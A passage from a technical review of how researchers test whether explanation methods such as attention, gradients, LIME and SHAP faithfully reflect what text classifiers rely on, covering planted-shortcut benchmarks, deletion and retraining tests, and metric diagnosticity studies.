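| Smoothed gradient | 61.0% | 91.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| LIME, 100 samples | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 54.9% | 65.9% |
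| Random order | 24.6% | 25.4% |

Most methods did much better on the ALBERT model, probably in part because that model depended more on the answer sentence. The comparison also puts LIME at a disadvantage. Rychener and colleagues estimated that running LIME with its default of 5,000 samples per text would take close to 200 days on a single graphics processor.

A task's definition determines what evidence a reader needs to justify an answer. A trained model can still reach the answer in another way, and judging by the 38%, this one often could. To prevent that, an experimenter has to change the data.

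### Why the labels have to be random

The simplest way to plant evidence is to add a feature to the training texts that helps predict the label. A 2020 method called *data staining* does this. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies it to MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and masks the stain in 10% of the training examples so that the model learns to handle texts without it.

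A model does not have to use a feature planted in its training data. Suppose an experimenter adds the word "the" to every positive beer review without changing the labels. A classifier could still rely on "delicious" and "awful", in which case an explanation that marked "the" would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier set of pictures of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. Its creators had assumed that the background was the correct explanation, but a model trained on the pictures was accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both together.

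Zhou and colleagues solve this by randomly reassigning the labels before planting any evidence. If a coin toss decides each review's label, "delicious" is equally common under both labels and doesn't help predict them. The experimenter then edits each text to match its new label. A classifier that ignored the edits would be right half the time on average. On 1,000 test reviews, it would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching 55% accuracy, so a classifier that reaches 97% is almost certainly using the edits.

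The labels can also be partly random. If each review keeps its original label with probability *r* and otherwise gets the opposite one, a classifier that ignores the planted words has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.8, for example, the original words can give an accuracy of up to 80%, so a perfect classifier needs the planted words only for the rest. The share of credit that the planted words should get then depends on how credit is defined. With Shapley values, the planted words raise accuracy from 50% to 100% if they are added first and from 80% to 100% if they are added second, for an average of 35 points. The original words add 30 points or none, for an average of 15. The planted words should therefore get at least 70% of the credit. Fully random labels avoid this complication because the original words then contribute nothing to the accuracy.

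*AttributionLab* (2023) objects that planting a feature in the data, as Zhou and colleagues did, does not guarantee that a network uses it. This is true when the labels can still be predicted from the original text. If the labels are random, however, high accuracy guarantees that the network uses the planted feature in some form, though not necessarily every instance of it.

### Beer reviews rewritten with "a" and "the"

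Zhou and colleagues applied this procedure to 12,000 of the BeerAdvocate reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that any article revealed the label and no other word did.

They first trained a recurrent classifier with attention, similar to those in the dispute over attention weights. It labelled more than 97% of the test reviews correctly. Articles, the planted evidence, made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than if attention had been spread evenly. Averaged over 11 training runs, the articles' share of attention was 10.3%.

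This result counts against treating attention as a score for words, but it doesn't show that the weights misrepresent the calculation. The network may attend to a neighbouring word that carries information from the article, as with "was" and "waste" in Jain and Wallace's film review.

Zhou and colleagues then added decoys. They split each review in half and matched the articles to the label in only one half. In the other half, they picked "a" or "the" at random and changed every article to it. The classifiers again exceeded 97% accuracy. The table gives the average share of attention over 11 runs, with the share of words in brackets.

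| Data | Articles matching the label | Decoy articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 10.3% (7.9%) | – | 89.7% (92.1%) |
| Evidence in first half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Evidence in second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

When the evidence was in the second half, the decoys received as much attention as the real evidence. The runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points in the attention on matching articles when the evidence was in the first half. One of those models put all its attention on the matching articles, and a researcher who had trained only that model would have judged attention very favourably.

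Selector-predictor models did far better. Zhou and colleagues tested Lei and colleagues' model and the HardKuma version by Bastings, Aziz and Titov. They dropped the penalty for scattered selections, because articles are scattered, and trained each model to select a fixed share of the text, between 7% and 15%. Precision and recall were close to the best possible at nearly every setting. At the lowest share, however, HardKuma tended to select the first few words of every review, though it still selected some articles.

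With decoys present, the selectors still picked almost only articles, but they missed some of the real ones and picked decoys instead. Lei and colleagues' version was worse in this respect, perhaps because its training was noisier. Some wrong choices were unavoidable at the higher settings, because the selectors had to pick up to 9% of the text and the matching articles made up only about 4%. But a selector could have filled the rest of the quota with words like "beer". Zhou and colleagues consider decoys more misleading than such words, because a reader who sees a marked "the" from the wrong half will assume that it influenced the prediction.

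The predictor may simply ignore many of the selected words, and the training objective did not penalise the selector for including them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested gradients, LIME and SHAP, but only on images. They added blurs, colour shifts, noise and watermarks to randomly labelled photographs of birds. No method consistently assigned nearly all its attribution to the altered area. SHAP did best, assigning 69% on average to the altered area when it covered 40% of the picture. They suggest that developers test an explanation method on a model certain to use a known feature before trusting it on a real model. Bastings and colleagues ran this kind of test for text on a larger scale.

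### Three kinds of planted shortcut

Bastings and colleagues had in mind a developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut, a simple rule that happens to work on the training data. Classifiers of film reviews, for example, learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. This shortcut depends on several words appearing in the right order. The three planted shortcuts reproduce these properties with special tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts.

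| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label |

To make a planted example, Bastings and colleagues took a text from the original data, chose a version of the shortcut at random, inserted its tokens at random positions and changed the label to match. These examples made each data set 20% larger. The labels of the planted examples are therefore as random as those of Zhou and colleagues, while the rest of the data remains an ordinary classification task. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens by itself into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not reliably indicate the label.

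The researchers used three data sets: SST2 (sentences of about 20 tokens from film reviews), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Only 9% of the comments are toxic, and a single toxic phrase is enough for a comment to be labelled toxic. For each combination of data set and shortcut, they trained an LSTM and a BERT classifier.

Two checks tested whether the classifiers used the shortcut. On new texts that all contained it, their accuracy was at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained on the original data, without the special tokens, got 50% on the same texts, which confirms that nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on unmodified texts by at most 0.6 points, so the classifiers had also learned the ordinary task.

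These checks are convincing for a single token. They are weaker for the two-token shortcuts, because every text in the planted test set contains the complete shortcut. A classifier that responded to "#0" and ignored the third token would still score 100%. The lone tokens in the training data make such a classifier less likely, but ruling it out would have required a test set with lone tokens. A method that finds only one of the two tokens may therefore be correct, because the classifier may use only that token.

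### Which methods and settings found the tokens

The main measure was precision over the top-ranked token for the single-token shortcut and over the top two tokens for the others. The table gives averages over the three data sets, in per cent. The placeholder baseline for integrated gradients is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
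|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 99 | 95 | 99 | 77 | 51 | 53 |
| Gradient, mean | 41 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 78 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 80 | 57 | 60 | 100 | 76 | 76 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 99 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 78 | 77 |

For BERT, the simplest method, the gradient norm, was the best. It found at least 96% of the planted tokens in eight of the nine tests and 87% in the other, which combined the token-in-context shortcut with the long IMDB reviews. Other researchers had dismissed the norm because it has no sign. Taking the mean of the same gradient instead of its norm lowered precision from 99% to 41% on single tokens. Bastings and colleagues point out that an earlier study using averaged gradients found only 12% to 13% of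 the tokens planted in SST2.

Rychener and colleagues, by contrast, describe summing the numbers in each token's gradient, which ranks tokens in the same order as taking the mean, and report good results. Their test was easier in one respect, since a method had to pick the right sentence out of about five. Errors on single tokens can cancel out over a sentence, but not when a method has to find one token in a review.

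Gradient times input was perfect on the LSTM's single tokens but poor on BERT's. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave BERT the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. A likely reason is that BERT rescales each token's numbers right after the embedding step. Multiplying all the embeddings by a constant therefore barely changes the output, yet both methods measure the effect of this scaling when the baseline is zero. With the mask token as the baseline, integrated gradients follows a path from one token to another, and the problem is smaller. Precision on IMDB's single tokens rose from 59% to 99% with this baseline.

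Other settings could undo that gain. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the single-token precision of the mask baseline from 69% to 27% on the Wikipedia comments. Integrated gradients found only 10% to 14% of BERT's ordered pairs when the baseline was a padding token and the output was the probability. For the other gradient methods, the choice between logit and probability made little difference.

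LIME was the most dependable method across the two kinds of classifier, provided it had enough samples. On single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, its precision for BERT was 67% with 100 samples, 98% with 1,000 and 100% with 3,000. Precision also depended on which token replaced the hidden words. On SST2 with the token-in-context shortcut, it was 88% with the unknown-word token and 62% with the mask token, which BERT never sees while it learns the task.

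Scores near 50% on the two-token shortcuts often mean that a method found one token and missed the other. A second measure, the average depth at which a ranking has included all the planted tokens, shows how far down the missed token was. For the LSTM on IMDB with the token-in-context shortcut, this depth was 212 tokens for gradient times input and 161 for a random order. A ranking that does worse than chance has probably given one of the tokens a strongly negative score. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a prediction can depend on a token that counts against it when considered alone, as "good" in "not good" showed. A norm cannot be negative, so it avoids this penalty. The test therefore favours unsigned scores, which suits a developer who is looking for any token that matters but not someone who wants to know whether a token supported or opposed the prediction.

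Each classifier was trained only once. Differences as large as 99% versus 41% that recur across nine tests are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones may be.

### From planted tokens to ordinary text

Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it provides a controlled reference for what a model relies on, which human rationales alone cannot. It gains known answers by giving up some realism, a trade-off that *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) also describes for artificial data in general. The planted tokens are new to the classifier, occur in few texts and determine the label by themselves. In a real review, praise is spread over many ordinary words, and the classifier could do without most of them. In Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, the remaining text still predicted the labels well after the annotator's rationales had been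 removed.

Failure to find planted tokens is therefore more informative than success. A setting that misses the one token that decides BERT's prediction is a poor choice for finding a dozen weak ones, but success shows only that a method can find an exceptionally conspicuous token. The gradient norm, for example, had failed on the stitched Yelp documents, which mix praise and complaint.

The ranking of methods can also change when the evidence is everyday words. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of well-known books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version, as in "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The task was to tell the versions apart, so only the altered words could reveal the label. Integrated gradients did best for every version of BERT, ahead of the plain gradient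 and LIME. However, when only the words for the sentence's subject had changed, most methods gave the altered words less than a quarter of their total score.

This is nearly the reverse of Bastings and colleagues' result, but part of the difference comes from the measure. Suppose a gradient norm gives "she" a score of 5 and ten other words a score of 1 each. It ranks the right word first, so its precision is 100%, but "she" receives only a third of the total score. Methods that give every word a little credit therefore do worse on a measure based on shares. Even so, a developer choosing a method for BERT would draw opposite conclusions from the two studies.

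In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. They kept the original labels, so GPT-2 could use the rest of the review as well as the name. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews (72 reviews), putting the name from the negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong name. When a name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, the wrong name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. Even a rare and unreliable shortcut can therefore affect predictions, which makes the single-token test more realistic than an odd token like "#0" suggests.

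The explanation methods had to give the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. A new method from Eshuijs and colleagues, which adds up what each token contributes through the attention heads that most affect the label, did about as well as LIME and needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. Switching off those heads cut the average damage done by the wrong name from 30 points to 6. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method may mislead when a model uses the whole sentence, since information about the sentence can collect at the final full stop, which then looks like the evidence. Tests with planted names would never expose this weakness. The researchers did not test the gradient norm.

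Gradients have done less well on unaltered text. *ICE* (2026) tests explanations of GPT-2 and newer language models by intervening on the marked tokens and comparing the effect with that of intervening on random ones. In 18 of 56 English tests based on deletion, the marked tokens had a smaller effect than random ones more often than a larger one. Most of these 18 tests involved gradient explanations, which gave their highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. *ICE* used different models and a different type of test from Bastings and colleagues, so its results do not refute their finding about BERT. They do show that the success of gradients on planted tokens does not justify using them on transformers in general.

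Natural shortcuts also tend to be weaker than planted ones, and a model may not use them at all. In MultiNLI, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when "never" occurs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, note that this does not show whether a classifier trained on the data relies on the word. They had a language model propose such patterns, kept those reliably associated with a label, and rewrote texts to remove a pattern without changing the meaning. BERT's predictions depended on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa's on six. They found no pattern that the classifiers exploited in the sentiment datasets SST2 and IMDB. Bastings and colleagues planted decisive tokens in these same two film-review collections, which may therefore contain few natural shortcuts of that sort for an explanation method to find.

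A developer also has to notice the shortcut without knowing what it is. Bastings and colleagues could compute precision because they knew which tokens to look for. A person reading the marks on an altered beer review might dismiss a highlighted "the" as noise. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted signals. They found that explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially if it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a signal when it did not. Precision on planted tokens cannot reveal such false alarms, because every classifier in the test uses the tokens. One could look for them by giving texts with the same tokens to a classifier that never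 learned the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues had trained such classifiers, but used them only to check that their accuracy was 50%.

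## Deletion tests and their correction, 2021 to 2026

Planted words provide a known correct explanation only for a classifier trained to use them. Researchers usually test explanations of ordinary classifiers by deleting words and measuring how the output changes, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, for example. These scores can mislead because deletion produces texts unlike any in the training data and a text often contains redundant evidence for the same label.

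### Strange texts and spare evidence

Training a classifier on whole reviews does not teach it how to classify a review with 95% of its words missing. Such a review is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. A tester deletes the word by replacing it with BERT's mask token, which never appeared when the model was trained for this task. The output for the mask token therefore depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings.

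Suppose two training runs both give "delicious" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.50 and the second 0.90. The comprehensiveness of "delicious" is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

Earlier critics had objected that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak. They reply that, in a finished model, replacing the word is what changed the output, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but a score computed on strange inputs also reflects the random seed.

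Spare evidence causes trouble even if the classifier handles fragments perfectly. Imagine a classifier that gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "great" or "liked" and 0 otherwise. If *g* and *l* are 1 when the corresponding word is present, the score is

*f* = *g* + *l* − *gl*

The table shows this rule applied to an example from *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021), "The movie is great. I really liked it."

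| Marked words | Score without them | Score from them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "great", "liked" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "movie" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Comprehensiveness gives "great" a score of 0, the same as "movie", which the classifier ignores. Sufficiency, where lower is better, does separate "great" from "movie", but it gives a perfect score whether or not the explanation includes "liked".

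### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a fragment of every training text to the training data. Each fragment has the same label as the full text and keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. In the dictionary example, training on the mask token with both labels would teach the model to output the overall share of positive words, so the seed would matter much less.

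One study first compared five ways of removing the same randomly chosen tokens from a text. A larger drop in accuracy indicated that the altered text was less like the text the model was trained on. Blocking attention to the tokens or replacing them with the mask token reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, replacing the tokens' embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token did. Training on masked copies of the texts almost eliminated such differences and raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points, but it lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets.

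The correction also changed the explanations' scores. The table shows these scores, in percentage points, for ordinary BERT models and for models trained on masked copies. Random search tries random subsets of the words and keeps the one with the best score. Local search, Hase and colleagues' own method, starts from random subsets and improves them step by step. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per text.

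| Method | Sufficiency, sentence pairs: ordinary | Masked training | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ: ordinary | Masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Most of these scores became worse. With the ordinary models, both searches found fragments of the sentence pairs that made BERT more confident than the full text did, so their sufficiency is negative. Hase and colleagues reason that inputs a model was never trained on can more easily push its confidence to an extreme. On BoolQ, the correction moved LIME from slightly below random search to slightly above it, although the margins of error overlap.

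Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so a good deletion score can result partly from searching for explanations that score well. Hase and colleagues accept choosing explanations by their scores once the model has been trained on masked text. But a score used to choose an explanation is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Masked training cannot fix a deletion test of a classifier already in use, because the retrained classifier may rely on different words. It also does not solve the problem of the OR rule, and it may even lead a model to learn redundant cues, since any one cue could be masked during training.

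### Masking and retraining in rounds

Madsen and colleagues deal with redundant evidence by removing it in rounds. They build on ROAR (remove and retrain), a test Hooker and colleagues developed for images. A tester masks the tokens that the explanation method scores highest in every text, trains a new model on the masked texts and measures its accuracy. If the method found the important words, accuracy should be lower than after masking random tokens. Under the OR rule, however, a method that marks only "great" would seem to fail, because the new model would learn to use "liked" instead.

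The recursive version masks 10% of the tokens, trains a new model, applies the explanation method to that model, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method will mark "liked" as important in the next round.

Madsen and colleagues summarise the result by taking the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method, then dividing it by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked. Suppose accuracy is 90% on full texts and 50% with everything masked, and that with half of each text masked it is 80% for random masking and 60% for the method. The areas are 10 and 25, so the method scores 40%. A score of zero or less means the method did no better than random masking.

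The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa.

| Method | LSTM: film sentences | LSTM: sentence pairs | LSTM: diabetes | RoBERTa: film sentences | RoBERTa: sentence pairs | RoBERTa: diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 16 | 37 | 67 | – | – | – |
| Gradient norm | 8 | 19 | 57 | 26 | 51 | 58 |
| Gradient times input | 28 | −11 | 34 | 19 | 41 | 53 |
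| Integrated gradients | 38 | −14 | 11 | 33 | 57 | 26 |

No method was reliably the best. Integrated gradients did best on film sentences with both networks, but with the LSTM it did worse than random masking on sentence pairs. Attention did best on the hospital records that indicate diabetes, where Jain and Wallace had found that shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions considerably. These records average about 2,200 tokens and repeat a lot of information. The original ROAR could not show that gradients were faithful on them, but the recursive version could.

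Since every round trains a new model, the results show how a method tends to perform on a type of network and a task, but they can't establish that an explanation of one particular model is correct. The rounds also take a lot of computation, and masking 10% of the tokens at a time can leave redundant evidence in place. When Madsen and colleagues masked the diabetes records one token at a time, using integrated gradients to choose the tokens, RoBERTa's F1 fell to 55% after 10 tokens. Masking about 51 tokens at once lowered it only to 65%.

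Masking can also reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues compute each explanation for the correct label, so a method may mark "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones. After masking, "bad" occurs only in positive reviews, and the retrained model can treat it as a sign of a positive review. Accuracy then rises, which makes the method look less faithful than it is.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a deletion test that masks text in rounds without retraining the model after each one. The model is trained once on masked text, and a separate check at each round tests whether the masked input still resembles the training data. The method can therefore test a single model, but only one trained for this purpose.

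### Testing the scores themselves

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example of deletion scores that contradict each other. For "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranked last of four methods on sufficiency but first on the share of words one must delete to change the label.

To find out which scores to trust, they estimated each score's diagnosticity, the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they paired explanations from LIME, occlusion and gradient methods with random ones, which they assumed were less faithful. The table shows averages over three data sets; chance is 50%.

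| Score | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last score does so badly because deleting one word rarely changes the label. When the label stays the same, both explanations get 0, and a tie counts as a failure.

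Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but their test is lenient, because a score that separates real explanations from random ones may still not show whether LIME or integrated gradients is better. Comprehensiveness should also favour LIME and occlusion, since they too work by hiding words. The test assumes that a real explanation is always better than a random one, which can be false. If the real explanation were better in only 80% of pairs, even a perfect score would have a diagnosticity of 80%.

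*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes softer deletion, in which a token's score sets its chance of removal. In its experiments, this raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) object that under this scheme, methods with different average scores keep different amounts of text. They rescale the scores so that the expected amounts are equal.

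### Smaller deletions

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) limit how much a test deletes. They first fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with up to 10% of their elements missing at random. They then delete a random half of the marked words, but never more than 10% of the text, and average the results of 50 draws. In a 200-word review with 60 marked words, half would be 30, so the limit reduces each deletion to 20. They use the same copy for every explanation method. Because its training deletions are random, they don't reveal the label as ROAR's can.

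Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, which gave them a set of explanations with a known order of quality. A sound test should rank the noisier versions lower. On one set of images, where a correct ranking would have given a rank correlation of −1, deleting the marked parts outright gave 0.81, nearly reversing the order, and F-Fidelity gave −0.60. On film-review sentences and BoolQ, however, outright deletion ranked the explanations almost perfectly.

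The difference probably comes from how well the models tolerate missing input. Masking 10% of the input lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, but it lowered an LSTM's accuracy on film sentences only from 82.5% to 79.8%. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler deletion scores for models that are robust to missing input, as many text classifiers are.

This advice seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues' large corrections, but the experiments tested different things. A biased score can still rank noisy copies of one explanation correctly, because enough noise makes an explanation worse by almost any measure. Comparing different methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, is harder. Robustness to masking also varied between text models: with 10% of the tokens masked, a small transformer lost 7.6 points on film sentences, compared with 2.6 for the LSTM.

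Zheng and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, their score can indicate how many words matter. The score rises as one marks more words, until the marks cover the most influential group, and later falls. With the default settings, however, the proof guarantees the fall only once the marks cover a fifth of the text. If the evidence is 20 words of a 200-word review, the score could peak anywhere between 20 and 40 marked words.

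### Explanations made false by design

Random scores and added noise are crude examples of bad explanations. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built more convincing ones to test metrics for written explanations, in which a language model states its reasons in sentences. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that Rihanna is a researcher for the first copy and that she is a lawyer for the second. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. A good metric should rate it higher than the lawyer explanation for that copy.

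Zaman and Srivastava tested several scores on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. No score preferred the right explanation significantly more than 50% of the time in all eight tests. The most reliable one, which measures how much rewording the explanation affects the answer, was above 50% in all eight but significantly so in only five. On the task that required several steps of reasoning, no score was significantly above 50%. Another score measures how much the answer's probability changes when the explanation is cut short. On fact-checking, it preferred the right explanation 75% of the time with Qwen 2.5 but only 42% with Gemma 2. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that the cut-off sentences are out-of-distribution inputs, which is also the objection to deleting words. When they recorded only whether the answer changed, the score preferred the right explanation 3% of the time with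 Qwen 2.5, down from 75%.

The test depends on the model adopting the false facts. If it does, it should assign a higher probability to the explanation that matches its own facts. On the analogy task, this happened less than half the time, so the poor results there may come from failed edits. Zaman and Srivastava did not test comprehensiveness or sufficiency for marked words, so their results do not establish how well those scores would perform.

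### Marked words against random words

In *ICE*, a study from March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and compare the marked words with random selections of the same size. If deletion damages every text, the damage affects both sides of this comparison. They also repeat each test with a second operation, replacing the unmarked words with words from other texts.

For each selection, Basu and Chakraborty compute how much of the prediction is retained, which is the same as Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency. Retention is the kept words' gain in score over an empty text, divided by the full text's gain. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text scores 0.50. Attention marks "gorgeous" and "seductive", which score 0.72 when the other words are deleted, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. With replacement,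 the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and scores 0.61, so retention is 0.11 / 0.28, or 0.39. The marked words have higher retention than 92% of the random selections under deletion and 68% under replacement.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). They used 500 texts per task, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores, and drew 50 random selections for each text. The table gives attention's win rates, the percentage of random selections that the tokens it selected beat, first for deletion and then for replacement.

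| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61 / 52 | 44 / 38 | 64 / 68 | 71 / 73 |
| LFM2 | 45 / 46 | 50 / 49 | 67 / 66 | 57 / 51 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53 / 53 | 71 / 92 | 86 / 43 | 56 / 57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53 / 52 | 53 / 75 | 85 / 74 | 48 / 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68 / 60 | 95 / 96 | 77 / 78 | 62 / 60 |
| Mistral | 58 / 56 | 84 / 90 | 71 / 68 | 52 / 43 |
| DeepSeek | 62 / 54 | 85 / 81 | 64 / 66 | 49 / 47 |

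The largest gap, 44 points, was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Gradients had a win rate of about 83% to 84% under both operations. Attention scored slightly higher than gradients under deletion but 41 points lower under replacement. Gaps this large were rare, and the median difference for attention on the short texts was 1.7 points. In five of the 28 attention settings, the choice of operation moved the result across 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence.

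Neither deletion nor replacement gives the true answer. On the long IMDB reviews, replacement usually produced higher win rates, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a review damages it badly. But replacement also produces nonsense, and the borrowed words can add evidence for another label. Basu and Chakraborty filtered out words typical of a label, but not for the news topics, so a word like "football" could end up in a report about politics.

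The marked words did worse than random ones in 18 of the 56 deletion settings, 14 of which used gradients and four attention. Nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, close enough to chance that sampling error could explain them. The other nine had lower win rates, which are harder to explain that way. But a low win rate does not prove that the marked words were irrelevant, because the test keeps those words and discards their context. In the earlier example of "not good", "not" reversed the prediction, but on its own it scored the same as an empty text.

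Some of the explanations came from models that could barely do the task. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled 52% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. Its explanations can show which words affected its output, but they reveal little about how a working sentiment classifier uses evidence. Changes to the prompt, including putting the sentence in quotation marks, raised accuracy to 74% and lowered attention's win rate from 73% to 60%. GPT-2 doesn't account for all the poor results, since 14 of the 48 settings without it were still below 50%.

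Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that agreed with human marks had higher win rates. On e-SNLI, the correlations between the two measures for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral were all between −0.02 and 0.04. With 351 to 493 texts per comparison, they could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.14. The GPT-2 result is also weak evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled only 31% of the sentence pairs correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so there was little reason to expect it to use the words people had marked.

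## Testing explanations with reviews edited one aspect at a time, 2022 to 2026

A deletion test can show that the marked words affected a prediction, but not whether they were about the right subject. This matters when a classifier rates one aspect of a text that discusses several. A reviewer may praise a restaurant's location and then write that "the service leaves much to be desired". When rating the service, the classifier should predict "negative", and an explanation should mark the complaint.

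### Sentences with more than one opinion

Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, trained BERT on sentences from restaurant and laptop reviews. Given a sentence and the name of an aspect, BERT labels the opinion about that aspect positive, negative or neutral. About 15% of the sentences have labels for several aspects. Annotators in an earlier project had marked the words that express each opinion, such as "good quality" in a sentence about a laptop's display.

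Wagner and Foster tested two explanation methods, LIME with 10,000 samples per sentence and the L2 norm of gradient times input. As in ROAR, they trained new classifiers on the masked sentences. The table gives average accuracy over 12 training runs.

| Chosen words | Only these words visible | These words masked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 84.6% | 69.3% |
| Random quarter | 72.2% | 80.8% |
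| Top quarter by gradient | 79.3% | 75.1% |
| Top quarter by LIME | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Opinion about the target aspect | 90.1% | 78.1% |
| Opinions about all aspects in the sentence | 87.5% | 72.8% |

Masking the quarter of words that LIME ranked highest harmed the classifier's predictions as much as masking the whole sentence, so LIME had found nearly all the useful words. It agreed much less well with the annotators. When function words are ignored, a method that marked every word would have an F1 of 60.6. LIME and the gradient method scored only slightly higher, and not in every run.

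Much of the disagreement came from length, because the methods marked a fixed share of each sentence while the annotated opinions covered anywhere from none to most of it. When Wagner and Foster used the annotations to pick the best length for each sentence, F1 rose to 84.2 for LIME and 81.1 for the gradient method, but this can't be done for new sentences, which have no annotations. The methods also marked words such as "food" and "service", which express no opinion but which a classifier needs to find the relevant one.

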